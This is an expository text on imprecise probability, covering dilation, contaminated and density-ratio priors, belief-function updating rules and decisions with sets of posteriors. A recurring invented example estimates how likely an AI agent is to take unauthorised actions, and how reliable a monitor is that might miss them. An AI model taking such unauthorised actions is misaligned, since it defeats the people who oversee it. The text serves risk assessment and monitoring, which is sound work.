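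*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives an example of a system that passes 100,000 tests without failure. If the tests are independent, the assessor can be 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.000047. If the assessor gives positive dependence a prior probability of just 0.0035, this bound rises to 0.1. (Salako and Zhao describe the difference as four orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 2,100.) The developers in the example were aiming for a failure probability of 0.00001, and a system that only just meets this target has a 37 per cent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. The absence of failures therefore makes perfect clustering nearly three times as probable relative to such a system, which is enough to account for the 1 per cent probability that the bound leaves for higher values.

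The effect is milder if the system might have no faults, since a faultless system is also certain to pass every test. In another example, an assessor is 70 per cent sure that a nuclear reactor's protection software is faultless. If the assessor has a 5 per cent doubt about positive dependence, the lowest confidence that the software's failure probability is below 0.0001 rises towards 0.933 and stays near it.

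A few failures can also help, because one failure among many successes rules out perfect clustering, and confidence can then approach 1 as further successes accumulate. However, this needs far more testing, and it doesn't work if the assessor's doubt about independence is too large compared with the prior confidence in the system.

Perfect clustering is an extreme assumption, and the company could reasonably reject it for an agent that does varied work for many users. It is harder to reject for the monitoring, because if a faulty monitor records every deployment as clean, the records are perfectly dependent even when the deployments are independent. Salako and Zhao list undetected failures and unusually easy tests among the reasons for a long run of successes, and recommend looking for separate evidence against them. The company could get some of that evidence by occasionally staging an unauthorised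 action to test the monitor. This would do more to support the next 1,000 clean records than collecting another 10,000 would.

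## Dilation: when every possible observation widens the interval

If nobody knows how two events are related, learning the outcome of one can widen the probability interval for the other, whatever that outcome is. The standard example comes from Walley's 1991 book, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld retell it. Someone tosses a coin twice. Each toss lands heads with probability exactly 1/2, but the second toss might always match the first, always differ from it, or depend on it to any degree in between. Before the tosses, every distribution in the set gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. After the first toss, that probability can be anything from 0 to 1, whether the first toss lands heads or tails.

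Let q be the probability that both tosses land heads. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and it determines the rest of the distribution. The probability of heads on the second toss is 2q after heads on the first and 1 − 2q after tails.

| How the tosses are related | q | Heads on the second toss, before any toss | After heads | After tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always differ | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
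| Independent | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always match | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

In each row, the last two columns average to 1/2, as they should for a single prior. The interval widens because the first and last rows move in opposite directions. The distribution that gives the upper end after heads gives the lower end after tails.

To define dilation, take an observation with several possible results, exactly one of which will occur. Write low(A) and up(A) for the lower and upper probabilities of an event A. The observation dilates A if, for every possible result B,

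low(A | B) < low(A) ≤ up(A) < up(A | B).

Wasserman and Seidenfeld call this strict dilation. They also use a weaker definition, under which only one end of the interval has to move after each result. The lead engineer's single quantile fits only the weaker definition, because the original 0.9 remained one end of the interval after either result. From here on, "dilation" means strict dilation.

The definition doesn't depend on how much the interval widens or how likely each result is. In another invented case, the company is about to deploy two different agents. Each has a probability of exactly 0.05 of taking an unauthorised action during its deployment, and the company knows nothing about how their failures are related. If the first agent takes an unauthorised action, the probability for the second runs from 0 to 1; if it doesn't, the probability for the second runs from 0 to 0.053. Both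 intervals contain 0.05, so this is dilation, but the company has a 95% chance of getting the narrower interval.

### What dilation requires

Wasserman and Seidenfeld's theorems use the difference

d = P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B),

which is positive if B makes A more likely, negative if B makes A less likely, and zero if the two are independent. Their necessary condition applies to an observation with two results, B and not-B, and to closed sets that include all mixtures of their members. If the observation dilates A, the set must contain a distribution with d = 0.

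When B dilates A, the smallest P(A | B) is below low(A), so the distribution that gives it has P(A | B) below its own P(A), which makes its d negative. By the same reasoning, the distribution that gives the largest P(A | B) has a positive d. Shifting the mixture from the first distribution to the second moves d continuously from negative to positive, so some mixture has d = 0. An analyst can therefore rule out dilation by showing that A and B are not independent under any distribution in the set.

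A sufficient condition for dilation is that, for every result B, at least one distribution with P(A) = low(A) has a negative d and at least one with P(A) = up(A) has a positive d. The first then has P(A | B) below low(A) and the second has P(A | B) above up(A), so the interval widens at both ends whatever the result. In Walley's example, every distribution gives heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2, which is both the lowest and the highest, so "always match" and "always differ" are enough to meet the condition.

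Some sets meet the necessary condition and still don't dilate. Nielsen and Stewart (2021), in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, give an example in which A starts with an interval of 0.25 to 0.625. One result changes it to 0.273 to 0.833 and the other to 0.056 to 0.923. Both new intervals are much wider, and the distributions at their ends have opposite signs of d. But this is not dilation, because the first new interval leaves out the values from 0.25 to 0.273.

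Nielsen and Stewart's example refuted Pedersen and Wheeler's published claim that a condition on the signs of d was both necessary and sufficient. In *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance* (2019), Pedersen and Wheeler presented a counterexample and a small repair. They also pointed out that dilation can be asymmetric, although d is the same whichever event comes first.

For example, suppose a set contains four distributions, all with P(A) = 1/2. In two of them, A and B are independent, with P(B) = 0.2 in one and 0.8 in the other. The other two have P(B) = 0.5, but B raises the probability of A to 0.55 in one and lowers it to 0.45 in the other. Learning whether B occurred changes the probability of A from exactly 1/2 to an interval of 0.45 to 0.55. Learning whether A occurred leaves the interval for B at 0.2 to 0.8, because the two distributions with dependence then give B a probability of 0.45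 or 0.55, well inside that interval.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld worked out the exact condition for the mixtures of two distributions, P and Q, whose values of d have the same size, γ, but opposite signs. Suppose B is the result that moves P(A) and Q(A) further apart, e is the difference between P(A) and Q(A), and m is the larger of the two probabilities of not-B. Then dilation occurs when γ/(e·m) is greater than 1. This means there must be more uncertainty in the set about how A and B are related than about A itself. Precise starting probabilities are therefore especially vulnerable, because when e = 0, P and Q only need to differ in the direction of the dependence.

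### Why fair coins make dilation hard to avoid

In Walley's example, the obvious cause of dilation is that nobody knows how the tosses are related. But dilation can occur even when the analyst knows that the original events are independent. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen use an event G with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and a fair coin toss that is independent of G. Let A be the event that either the coin lands heads and G occurs, or it lands tails and G doesn't. A has a probability of exactly 1/2, whatever the probability of G. If the coin lands heads, A occurs exactly when G does, so its probability is between 0.1 and 0.9. If the coin lands tails, A occurs exactly when G doesn't, which gives the same interval.

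For the company, the probability of an unauthorised action lies between 0.01 and 0.10. Matching a coin to this event doesn't cause dilation, because the interval after heads would be 0.01 to 0.10, which excludes 1/2. Adding a second random device, such as a ball drawn from a bag of 100 in which 47 are red, can cause it. Let G be the event that the deployment includes an unauthorised action, or the ball is red, or both. The probability of G lies between 0.475 and 0.523, which includes 1/2. The probability that the coin matches G is exactly 1/2 before the toss, 0.475 to 0.523 after heads, and 0.477 to 0.525 after tails.

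Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that if a set of priors gives some event an imprecise probability strictly between 0 and 1, an analyst can use this kind of construction, adding independent random devices with exact probabilities, to build an event that a fair coin toss dilates. Someone who accepts that fair coins exist and insists on avoiding dilation entirely must therefore give up sets of priors, apart from trivial cases.

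This is a strong result, but the events it produces are contrived. No manager needs to know whether a coin matches a combination of a red ball and an unauthorised action. The theorem shows that dilation will occur somewhere, but not whether it will affect a question anyone asks.

### Contaminated sets and density-ratio sets

Robust Bayesian analysts often use the contaminated sets introduced earlier, which give weight 1 − ε to a base distribution and ε to any other. Here the contamination applies to the joint distribution of A and B. Suppose the two events are independent under the base distribution, each with probability 1/2, and ε is 0.1.

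Before the observation, the base contributes 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, to the probability of A, and the contamination adds between 0 and 0.1, so the interval is 0.45 to 0.55. If B occurs, the base contributes 0.225 to "A and B" and 0.45 to B. The probability of A is then lowest when the whole 0.1 of contamination falls on "B without A", which gives 0.225/0.55, or 0.41. It is highest when the 0.1 falls on "A and B", which gives 0.325/0.55, or 0.59. The interval is the same if B doesn't occur, since the whole 0.1 can also fall on outcomes without B.

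Learning the result removes half of the base's weight but may remove none of the contamination's. The contamination's largest possible share therefore rises from 0.10 to 0.18, which is also the width of the new interval.

The set doesn't dilate A if B is informative enough. For a contaminated set, dilation occurs exactly when ε is larger than all of the following, where P is the base distribution:

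- d/[P(A)·P(not-B)]
- d/[P(not-A)·P(B)]
- −d/[P(A)·P(B)]
- −d/[P(not-A)·P(not-B)]

When both events have probability 1/2 and ε is 0.1, learning whether B occurs has to move the base probability of A by at least 0.05 to prevent dilation. Suppose that probability becomes 0.6 if B occurs and 0.4 if it doesn't. The intervals for A are then 0.49 to 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.51. They are as wide as they would be if the events were independent, but one is higher and the other lower, and neither contains the original interval of 0.45 to 0.55. Wasserman and Seidenfeld describe the events that a set dilates as "sufficiently independent". When the base distribution is continuous, some pairs of events are independent under it, so every contaminated set dilates some event, however small ε is.

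A density-ratio set avoids this. In its simplest form, it contains every density on the range from 0 to 1 whose highest value is at most k times its lowest. The next table compares it with the contaminated set and with the set of all distributions that give every event a probability within 0.1 of the base's.

| Set | A before the observation | A after either result |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, ε = 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
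| Within 0.1 of the base for every event | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Density ratio, k = 1.22 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.45 to 0.55 |

In a density-ratio set, an event with base probability a has an upper probability of

k·a/(k·a + 1 − a),

which rises with a. Conditioning on B discards the part of each density outside B and rescales the rest. The ratio of the highest to the lowest value in what remains is still at most k, so the same formula gives the new upper probability, with the base probability of A given B in place of a. For dilation, the upper probability would have to rise after both results. The base probability of A would then have to rise after both as well, which is impossible because the two new values must average to the old one.

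Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that, among symmetric sets built around the uniform distribution, only density-ratio sets have this immunity. A set is symmetric if, for every density it contains, it also contains every rearrangement of that density along the scale. Symmetry makes sense for someone who has no reason to treat one part of the scale differently from another, but the company's engineers expect p to be near 0. The argument in the last paragraph also works for other base distributions, so density-ratio sets around an expert's prior are immune too. The theorem doesn't show that they are the only immune sets around that prior.

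The immunity also fails once the analyst adds an exactly fair coin. With k = 1.22, a density-ratio set gives an event with base probability 1/2 an interval of 0.45 to 0.55, so it cannot include a coin whose probability is exactly 1/2. A larger set that includes such a coin is no longer a density-ratio set, and the earlier construction again produces dilation.

### Data with a likelihood

In these examples, the set of distributions did not fix how the observation was related to the event. A statistician usually has a likelihood that fixes this relation, and only the prior is imprecise. Wasserman and Seidenfeld examined this case for sets of priors that, like those in conservative Bayesian inference, fix only the probability of each of several intervals for p.

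Let A be the event that p lies in one of these intervals. The data dilate A if two conditions hold for every possible record. First, the lowest likelihood inside the interval must be less than the average of the highest likelihoods in the other intervals, weighted by those intervals' prior probabilities. Second, the highest likelihood inside it must be greater than the average of the lowest likelihoods in the others, weighted the same way. So A can't dilate if some possible record gives every value of p inside the interval a higher likelihood than every value outside it.

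Suppose an analyst divides the range from 0 to 1 into five equal intervals, gives each a probability of 0.2, and observes a single deployment. After an event, the probability that p is between 0.8 and 1 rises to between 0.29 and 0.45. After a clean deployment, it falls to between 0 and 0.09. Both ranges are wide for a probability that started out exact, but neither contains 0.2, so this probability does not dilate. One deployment provides little evidence about whether p is in the middle interval, 0.4 to 0.6, and the probability of that interval does dilate, to between 0.14 and 0.27 after either outcome.

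With any number of equal intervals and one observation, only the middle one or two dilate. These cover a fifth of the range with five intervals and a fiftieth with 100. Wasserman and Seidenfeld concluded that likelihoods seem to mitigate dilation, and that in this example it disappears as the analyst specifies the prior more precisely. They were less sure how likely the data are to fall where the interval widens.

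With only a few intervals, dilation can persist however much data the company collects. The lead engineer's two statements gave a probability of 0.4 that p is between 0.0001 and 0.01. After one deployment, that probability is 0.398 to 0.444 if the deployment was clean and 0.0004 to 0.80 if it was not. After 20 clean deployments, it is 0.36 to 0.444, and after 1,000 it is practically 0 to 0.444. The range of probabilities extends on both sides of 0.4 for every possible record, however long, because a prior can place its mass in each interval close to the boundaries, where neighboring intervals have nearly the same likelihood.

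A safety manager is more likely to ask whether p is at most 0.01. A clean record never lowers the engineer's probability of 0.9 for that claim, so the interval doesn't dilate. With the same set of priors, whether the company encounters dilation depends partly on which question it asks.

### What happens as data accumulate

More detailed observations can make dilation worse. In the contaminated set with ε = 0.1, suppose we observe a full record of several fair coin tosses that are independent of A under the base distribution. Any particular record of m tosses has probability 1/2^m under the base distribution, but the contamination can put its whole 0.1 on that record. The interval for A is 0.18 wide after one toss, 0.31 after two, 0.78 after five and 0.99 after ten, when it runs from 0.004 to 0.996.

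A likelihood prevents this failure, because the contamination can then affect only the prior and not the probabilities of the records. But it doesn't prevent every failure. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1994), in *The Extent of Dilation of Sets of Probabilities*, studied how posteriors from the same set can diverge as evidence increases. Wasserman and Seidenfeld also cite Pericchi and Walley (1991), who found that with normal data and a contaminated prior, the lower and upper posterior probabilities of a standard interval around the sample average move apart as the sample grows.

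Suppose an analyst takes n measurements with a standard deviation of 1 and computes the textbook 95 per cent interval, the sample average plus or minus 1.96/√n. Before any data are collected, the probability that this interval will contain the true value is exactly 0.95 under every prior, because it is 0.95 for each possible true value. Now suppose the base prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with 10 per cent contamination, and the sample average is 0, its expected value under the base prior.

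| Measurements | Lowest posterior probability that the interval contains the true value | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.889 | 0.970 |
| 1,000 | 0.627 | 0.989 |
| 100,000 | 0.155 | 0.999 |

Every possible average gives a range that contains 0.95, so this is dilation, and it gets worse with more data. As the textbook interval shrinks, the smooth base prior puts less probability near it, but the contamination can still put its whole 0.1 at one point just outside the interval, where the data fit almost as well as they do inside.

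The practical harm is smaller than the table suggests. With 100,000 measurements, the textbook interval extends only 0.006 on either side of the average. Widening it to 0.015 on either side raises its lowest posterior probability above 0.999. All the posteriors in the set concentrate around the same value and disagree about it by only a few thousandths. If the analyst instead uses a density-ratio set of priors with k = 1.22, the posterior probability of the textbook interval stays between about 0.94 and 0.96 in large samples.

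These results are compatible with the theorems showing that opinions merge as evidence accumulates. Stewart and Nielsen describe a version for sets of priors that Schervish and Seidenfeld proved. It covers the mixtures of finitely many distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. It doesn't cover a set with unrestricted contamination, because for any single point, such a set includes a prior that puts extra weight on that point.

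### Surprise, contraction and distention

Dilation differs from the widening that follows a surprise, though the two are easy to confuse. When the prior strength could vary, the company's interval widened after 6 events in 20 deployments but narrowed after 1. An engineer could therefore have known in advance only that some results would widen it. The wider interval also lay entirely above the original one. Dilation can occur without a surprise, as when either result of a fair coin toss widens the interval.

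The opposite of dilation is for the new interval to lie strictly inside the old one whatever the result. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) calls this contraction and regards it as at least as unsettling as dilation, because an analyst who knew that certain values would be eliminated whatever the result could have eliminated them at the start. The generalized Bayes rule can't produce contraction when the observation has finitely many possible results. Each prior's probability for A is an average of its probabilities after the various results, so at least one result must leave the lower end of the interval no higher than it was. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives an exception with infinitely many possible results, in which A's probability is imprecise before the observation and exact after every result.

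Stewart and Nielsen also object to presenting dilation as the reverse of merging opinions, as Herron and colleagues and other writers on dilation have often done. The merging theorems measure disagreement by total variation distance, which takes every event into account, whereas dilation concerns a single event. Stewart and Nielsen therefore define distention, which occurs when the largest total variation distance between members of the set increases after every possible result.

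Dilation can occur without an increase in the total variation distance between distributions, and the distance can increase without dilation. In the example of the coin that matches G, the two distributions that give G probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 disagree about G by 0.8. Their total variation distance is therefore 0.8 before the toss, and it is still 0.8 after heads or tails. The toss dilates A even if the set contains only these two distributions, but it does not make them disagree more overall. In another of Stewart and Nielsen's examples, the distance rises from 0.100 to 0.167 after one result and to 0.107 after the other, although no observation dilates any event.

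For a group of experts, distention may be more worrying than dilation. Suppose a safety board will act only when its members' probabilities for every relevant event are within some tolerance of each other. Stewart and Nielsen note that, for certain groups, someone who wanted to block a decision could design an experiment that would push the members further apart whatever the result.

### Where the extra uncertainty comes from

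In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that dilation doesn't introduce new uncertainty, because the analyst knew little about the joint distribution of A and B to start with. The probability of A alone is like a projection of that joint distribution, and a projection can be a single point even when the object projected is large. Conditioning on B reveals the hidden uncertainty. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and suggested treating dilation as a diagnostic for uncertainty hidden in the original set.

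The explanation fits Walley's example well. From the beginning, the set allowed every value of q from 0 to 1/2, and the exact probability of 1/2 for the second toss didn't depend on q. The explanation also fits the coin that matches G, since the distance of 0.8 was there before the toss.

Goutis's argument is less satisfying when dilation and distention occur together. In another example from Stewart and Nielsen, the interval for A starts at 0.21 to 0.31, and the two distributions never differ by more than 0.29 on any event. After one result the interval for A is 0.026 to 0.328, and after the other it is 0.026 to 0.484. In both cases the distributions disagree about A by more than they disagreed about any event before, so an analyst who had checked the interval for every event in advance would not have found a disagreement this large. Goutis is still right that conditioning adds no new assumptions,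 because the joint distributions determine all these numbers.

Goutis's explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to ask experts how the events are related before collecting the evidence. Suppose the company's two agents run on the same model, and the engineers agree that a failure by one can't make a failure by the other less likely. After an unauthorised action by the first agent, the second agent's probability of failure then runs from 0.05 to 1. After a clean deployment of the first, it runs from 0 to 0.05. The first interval is still very wide, but the company now knows which way to revise its estimate.

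Wasserman and Seidenfeld admitted in 1994 that nobody had measured how often dilation affects events that people care about. They knew of a few real cases. Lavine had found it in predictions for exponential data, and Weichselberger and Pöhlmann had found it in an expert system and suggested not gathering the information that caused it. Wasserman and Seidenfeld advised robust Bayesians not to worry about dilation for the time being, but not to dismiss it as unimportant.

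## Other rules for updating a set, and whether dilation is a fault

Not everyone accepts Wasserman and Seidenfeld's advice not to worry about dilation. Critics argue that evidence should help a person or, at worst, make no difference. They say that if an observation leaves someone less certain whatever it shows, that person must be misusing it. Some conclude that beliefs should be precise, while others keep sets of priors but update them differently.

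### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White gave the sharpest version of the complaint in 2010. A person has no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend writes "yes" on one side of a fair coin and "no" on the other, putting the correct answer on heads, then paints over the heads and tails markings so that nobody can tell which side is which. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with "yes" up.

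The coin has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads and the claim must now have the same probability. Before the toss, heads had a probability of 1/2 and the claim had an interval of 0 to 1. A coin toss seems to reveal nothing about the claim, so the claim keeps its interval and the probability of heads widens to 0 to 1. "No" would have widened it just as much. White found it absurd to lose confidence in a fair coin this way, and concluded that the claim should have had a probability of 1/2 from the start.

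White's argument assumes that "yes" is no evidence about whether the coin landed heads. For someone with a single prior, this is correct only if the claim has a probability of exactly 1/2. If its probability is 1/3, the probability of heads is 1/3 after "yes" and 2/3 after "no". The argument can also produce inconsistent probabilities. If exactly one of three rival claims is true and the person has no idea which, applying White's reasoning to each gives all three a probability of 1/2, for a total of 1.5 instead of 1.

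In Walley's two-toss case, the same reasoning would leave the probability of heads on the second toss at 1/2 after the first lands heads. That would require every prior in the set to treat the tosses as independent, but in the example, nobody knows whether they are. James Joyce pointed out in a 2011 reply to White that one event can be uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because nobody knows how they interact, and that only independence justifies leaving the probability unchanged.

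Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, raises a different objection, based on Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle. It says, roughly, that people who know what they will believe after learning something should believe it already. If the probability of heads will be the interval from 0 to 1 whichever side of White's coin lands up, it should be that interval now, although everyone knows the coin is fair. Topey argues that defenders of Joyce's account must either find a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept precise probabilities in White's case.

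A defender of dilation can reply that the two results lead to the same interval but not to the same belief. In the two-toss case, most priors give different probabilities after heads and after tails, and each prior's two probabilities average to 1/2, as van Fraassen's principle requires. This reply works well for an analyst who has the whole set, but less well for a manager who receives only the interval, which is 0 to 1 after either result.

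### Independence and irrelevance

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, argue that the most striking examples of dilation rest on a confusion between different kinds of independence. If two events are independent under every prior in the set, they are completely independent, and learning about one can't dilate the other's probability interval. One event is irrelevant to another if learning about it leaves the other's interval unchanged, which implies independence for a single prior but not for a set of priors.

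In one example, a thick coin lands black with probability 0.3, white with probability 0.3 and on its edge with probability 0.4. An announcer truthfully reports black and white, but reports an edge as either colour for unknown reasons. Whatever the announcer reports for the first toss, the probability of a black report for the second lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Each report is therefore irrelevant to the other, but the two may not be independent, because the announcer could be coordinating them.

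Pedersen and Wheeler accept dilation in the two-toss case, where the dependence really is unknown. In White's puzzle, they think White and Joyce are each half right. They replace the claim with a second coin of unknown bias and the message with "match" or "split". They say Joyce is right that the message and the first coin are dependent, but White can still treat the message as irrelevant and keep the first coin's probability of heads at 1/2.

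This compromise has a serious difficulty, which is that it removes the second coin's unknown bias. The second coin lands heads if the first lands heads and the message is "match", or if the first lands tails and the message is "split". If every prior keeps the first coin at 1/2 after either message, each of these cases has half the probability of its message. The probabilities of the two messages sum to 1, so the second coin's probability of heads is exactly 1/2. Pedersen and Wheeler build a different set of distributions when they ask how the first toss affects the message, so no single set of priors supports their whole answer.

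They also defend the compromise with a betting game. A player bets one euro on how the first coin landed, and the bet counts only when the coins match. A player who guesses by flipping another fair coin breaks even on average, whatever the second coin's bias. But random guessing at even stakes breaks even against any coin, so the game doesn't show that 1/2 is still the right probability. If the second coin lands heads 20 per cent of the time, for example, the first coin will have landed heads in only 20 per cent of the matching rounds. Someone who knew this could bet on tails at even odds and win an average of 60 cents per euro staked.

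The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided dilation by always keeping the most precise estimate available. His policy leaves the second toss at 1/2 in Walley's case and White's coin at 1/2 whichever side lands up. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this conflicts with Bayesian updating. The policy could also be dangerous, because after one of the company's two agents takes an unauthorised action, it would keep the probability of the other doing so at 0.05, even if both agents ran on the same model and might well fail together.

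### Belief functions and three ways to update them

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer approached updating through evidence theory, which assigns sets of outcomes nonnegative weights, called masses, that add up to 1. The Belief in an event is the total mass on sets that lie entirely inside it, and its Plausibility is the total mass on sets that overlap it. A belief function assigns each event its Belief.

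Belief and Plausibility are also the lower and upper probabilities from a set of priors, with one prior for every way of dividing each mass among the outcomes in the set that mass is assigned to. Some sets of priors, including the one in the two-toss case, don't have this form.

Ruobin Gong and Xiao-Li Meng compare three updating rules in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, using a puzzle about three prisoners. One of A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. If C is the lucky one, the guard had to name B. If A is, the guard could have named B or C, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. The belief function therefore puts a mass of 1/3 on each of these sets:

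- A lives, and the guard names B or C
- B lives, and the guard names C
- C lives, and the guard names B

Let g be the probability that the guard names B if A is to live. Given that the guard named B, the probability that A lives is g/(1 + g). This probability rises from 0 to 1/2 as g rises from 0 to 1, so the generalized Bayes rule gives the interval [0, 1/2].

Dempster's rule keeps the part of each set that is consistent with the evidence, discards sets with no such part, and rescales the remaining masses. For an event X and evidence E, the upper probability is the largest P(X and E) divided by the largest P(E), even if the two maxima come from different priors. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of not-X. When the guard names B, equal masses remain on "A lives" and "C lives", so the probability that A lives is exactly 1/2.

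Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule as an alternative in 1977. It keeps only the sets that lie entirely within the evidence, so the lower probability is the smallest P(X and E) divided by the smallest P(E). The set in which A lives also includes the guard naming C, so the rule discards it and gives A a zero probability of living.

| Rule | A's chance if the guard names B | If the guard names C | Value of g that produces the answers |
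|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule, guard chooses at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Generalized Bayes rule | 0 to 1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Dempster's rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 after B, 0 after C |
| Geometric rule | 0 | 0 | 0 after B, 1 after C |

A's chance of living was exactly 1/3 before the guard spoke, so the generalized Bayes rule dilates it. Whatever the guard says, Dempster's rule raises it and the geometric rule lowers it. Gong and Meng call such a one-way shift sure loss, because a bettor who follows it can be certain to lose money. For example, a follower of Dempster's rule might pay 0.64 beforehand for a bet that returns 1 if A dies, when the probability of that is 2/3. After the guard speaks, the same person might pay 0.48 for a bet that returns 1 if A lives. Together the two bets cost 1.12 and always return 1.

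The generalized Bayes rule never causes sure loss. Gong and Meng object that its upper bound of 1/2 comes from g = 1 after one answer and g = 0 after the other, so no single prior could give both bounds. This is a reason not to combine the two upper bounds, but each interval is still correct for the answer A actually hears.

The wide interval can still be enough to make a decision. If the guard names B and then lets A swap fates with C, as in the Monty Hall problem, A should accept, because C's chance of surviving is at least 1/2 and A's is at most 1/2 under every prior.

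For a broad class of sets that includes belief functions, Gong and Meng prove that the intervals from Dempster's rule and the geometric rule lie inside those from the generalized Bayes rule, so if either rule dilates an event, the generalized Bayes rule does too. They also prove that when an observation has two possible results and one of the first two rules dilates an event, the other contracts it.

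In their invented election poll, 40 per cent of voters give both their party and their preferred candidate, 20 per cent give only their party, 20 per cent give only their candidate, and 20 per cent give neither. One candidate's support lies between 0.30 and 0.70. Learning a voter's party, whichever it is, changes this interval to 0.17 to 0.83 under the generalized Bayes rule, 0.29 to 0.71 under Dempster's rule, and 0.33 to 0.67 under the geometric rule. With fewer unanswered questions, Dempster's rule contracts the interval and the geometric rule dilates it, so neither rule reliably prevents dilation.

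Gong and Meng suggest choosing a rule by asking what the evidence means. Suppose nobody knows anything about a boxer's chances against a wrestler, and a witness reports that a fair coin landed heads if and only if the boxer won. Dempster's rule gives the boxer a probability of 1/2, and the generalized Bayes rule gives the interval from 0 to 1. The answer 1/2 is right if the coin somehow decided the fight, but the interval is more sensible if the witness happened to see two results that agreed.

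### Discarding priors that predicted badly

For the prisoners, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as updating only the prior with g = 1, the one that made the guard's statement most likely. Maximum-likelihood updating generalizes this idea by updating only the priors that gave the data the highest probability and discarding the rest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed it in 1993 and showed that it agrees with Dempster's rule for a broad class of sets.

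A milder version uses a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the analyst keeps every prior that gave the data at least a tenth of the highest probability that any prior in the set gave them. A threshold of 0 keeps every prior, as the generalized Bayes rule does, and a threshold of 1 is maximum-likelihood updating.

These methods can cure inertia, but they don't help with the two-toss case. Every prior gave heads on the first toss a probability of 1/2, so all of them predicted it equally well and the methods discard none. The same is true of White's coin, because "yes" had a probability of 1/2 under every prior.

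Gong and Meng prove that the generalized Bayes rule and the geometric rule cannot narrow a vacuous interval if the evidence has a lower probability above 0. For the generalized Bayes rule, this is because P(X given E) can't exceed P(X)/P(E). If the set contains priors with P(X) arbitrarily close to 0 while P(E) stays above a fixed level, the lower probability of X remains 0. The same argument for not-X keeps the upper probability at 1. Under perfect monitoring, the interval in Walley's near-ignorance model can narrow because the model's lower probability for a clean deployment is 0. Piatti and colleagues found that a clean record no longer narrows the interval if monitoring can miss events.

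Suppose the company knows that its agent is either good, with p = 0.01, or bad, with p = 0.20, but has no idea which. This example is invented. The probability that the agent is bad starts as the whole range from 0 to 1. After clean deployments, the lower end of the range stays at 0, and the table gives the upper end.

| Method | 1 clean | 20 clean | 40 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes rule | 1 | 1 | 1 |
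| Threshold 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.020 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 1 | 0.129 | 0.002 |
| Threshold 0.5 | 1 | 0.014 | 0.0002 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Generalized Bayes rule, prior probability of bad at most 0.99 | 0.988 | 0.583 | 0.019 |

Any threshold above 0 eventually overcomes the inertia, but the answer after 20 deployments depends almost entirely on the threshold the analyst chose. Maximum-likelihood updating rules out a bad agent far too soon, after a single clean deployment, even though a bad agent would produce one 80 per cent of the time.

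The answer can also depend on the order of the data. Suppose the company sees 20 clean deployments and another 20 with 4 events, and applies maximum-likelihood updating after each batch. If the clean batch comes first, the only remaining prior gives "bad" a probability of 0, and no later evidence can raise it. If the batch with events comes first, the only remaining prior gives "bad" a probability of 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the interval for "bad" is 0.986 to 0.999 if the clean batch comes first and 0.892 to 1 if it comes second.

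The analyst can remove this dependence by testing every prior in the original set on the full record each time, which gives 0.878 to 1. But a prior discarded after one batch may then return after the next. This violates Levi's requirement that every distribution permissible after new evidence come from one that was permissible before it.

The other remedy is to exclude extreme priors before seeing the data, and philosophers disagree about whether the evidence can ever justify this. Joyce accepted that people in profound ignorance can't learn, because learning requires some prior view about how data should change one's beliefs. Susanna Rinard argued in 2013 that this failure to learn, called inertia, counts against representing a lack of evidence with the interval from 0 to 1. Aron Vallinder later argued that inertia affects many more cases than people had realised, and that it is hard to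 avoid without giving up the original reason for using sets, which was to admit every prior compatible with the evidence. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) replies that inertia isn't an issue for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

Walley's model with perfect monitoring supports Bradley, but it learns only because the analyst fixes s, and nothing in the company's records determines s. Vallinder's complaint therefore still applies to anyone who claims that the evidence alone selects the priors. It matters less to an analyst willing to defend a judgment. After 40 clean deployments, a manager who caps the prior probability of a bad agent at 0.99 gets almost the same upper bound as one who discards priors using a threshold of 0.01. Both must choose a number, but it is easier to ask an engineer whether 0.99 is a reasonable limit on the chance that the agent is bad than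 to ask how badly a prior may predict before the analyst discards it. The manager who uses the cap also keeps the generalized Bayes rule and its protection against sure loss.

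## Making decisions with a set of posteriors

The best action can differ across the posteriors in a set. Suppose that pausing a deployment has a loss of 1 unit and an unauthorised action has a loss of 20 (both figures are invented). If p is the probability of an unauthorised action, letting the deployment run has an expected loss of 20p, so pausing is better when p is above 0.05. After 1 event in 20 deployments, updating the engineers' priors with strengths from 5 to 40 gives values of p between 0.030 and 0.083. The expected loss from running is therefore between 0.6 and 1.67, compared with 1 for pausing. Running has the lower expected loss under some of the priors, and pausing has the lower expected loss under others.

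A manager who uses the worst-case rule, which statisticians call Gamma-maximin, picks the option whose largest expected loss across the set of priors is smallest. That loss is 1.67 for running and 1 for pausing, so the manager pauses.

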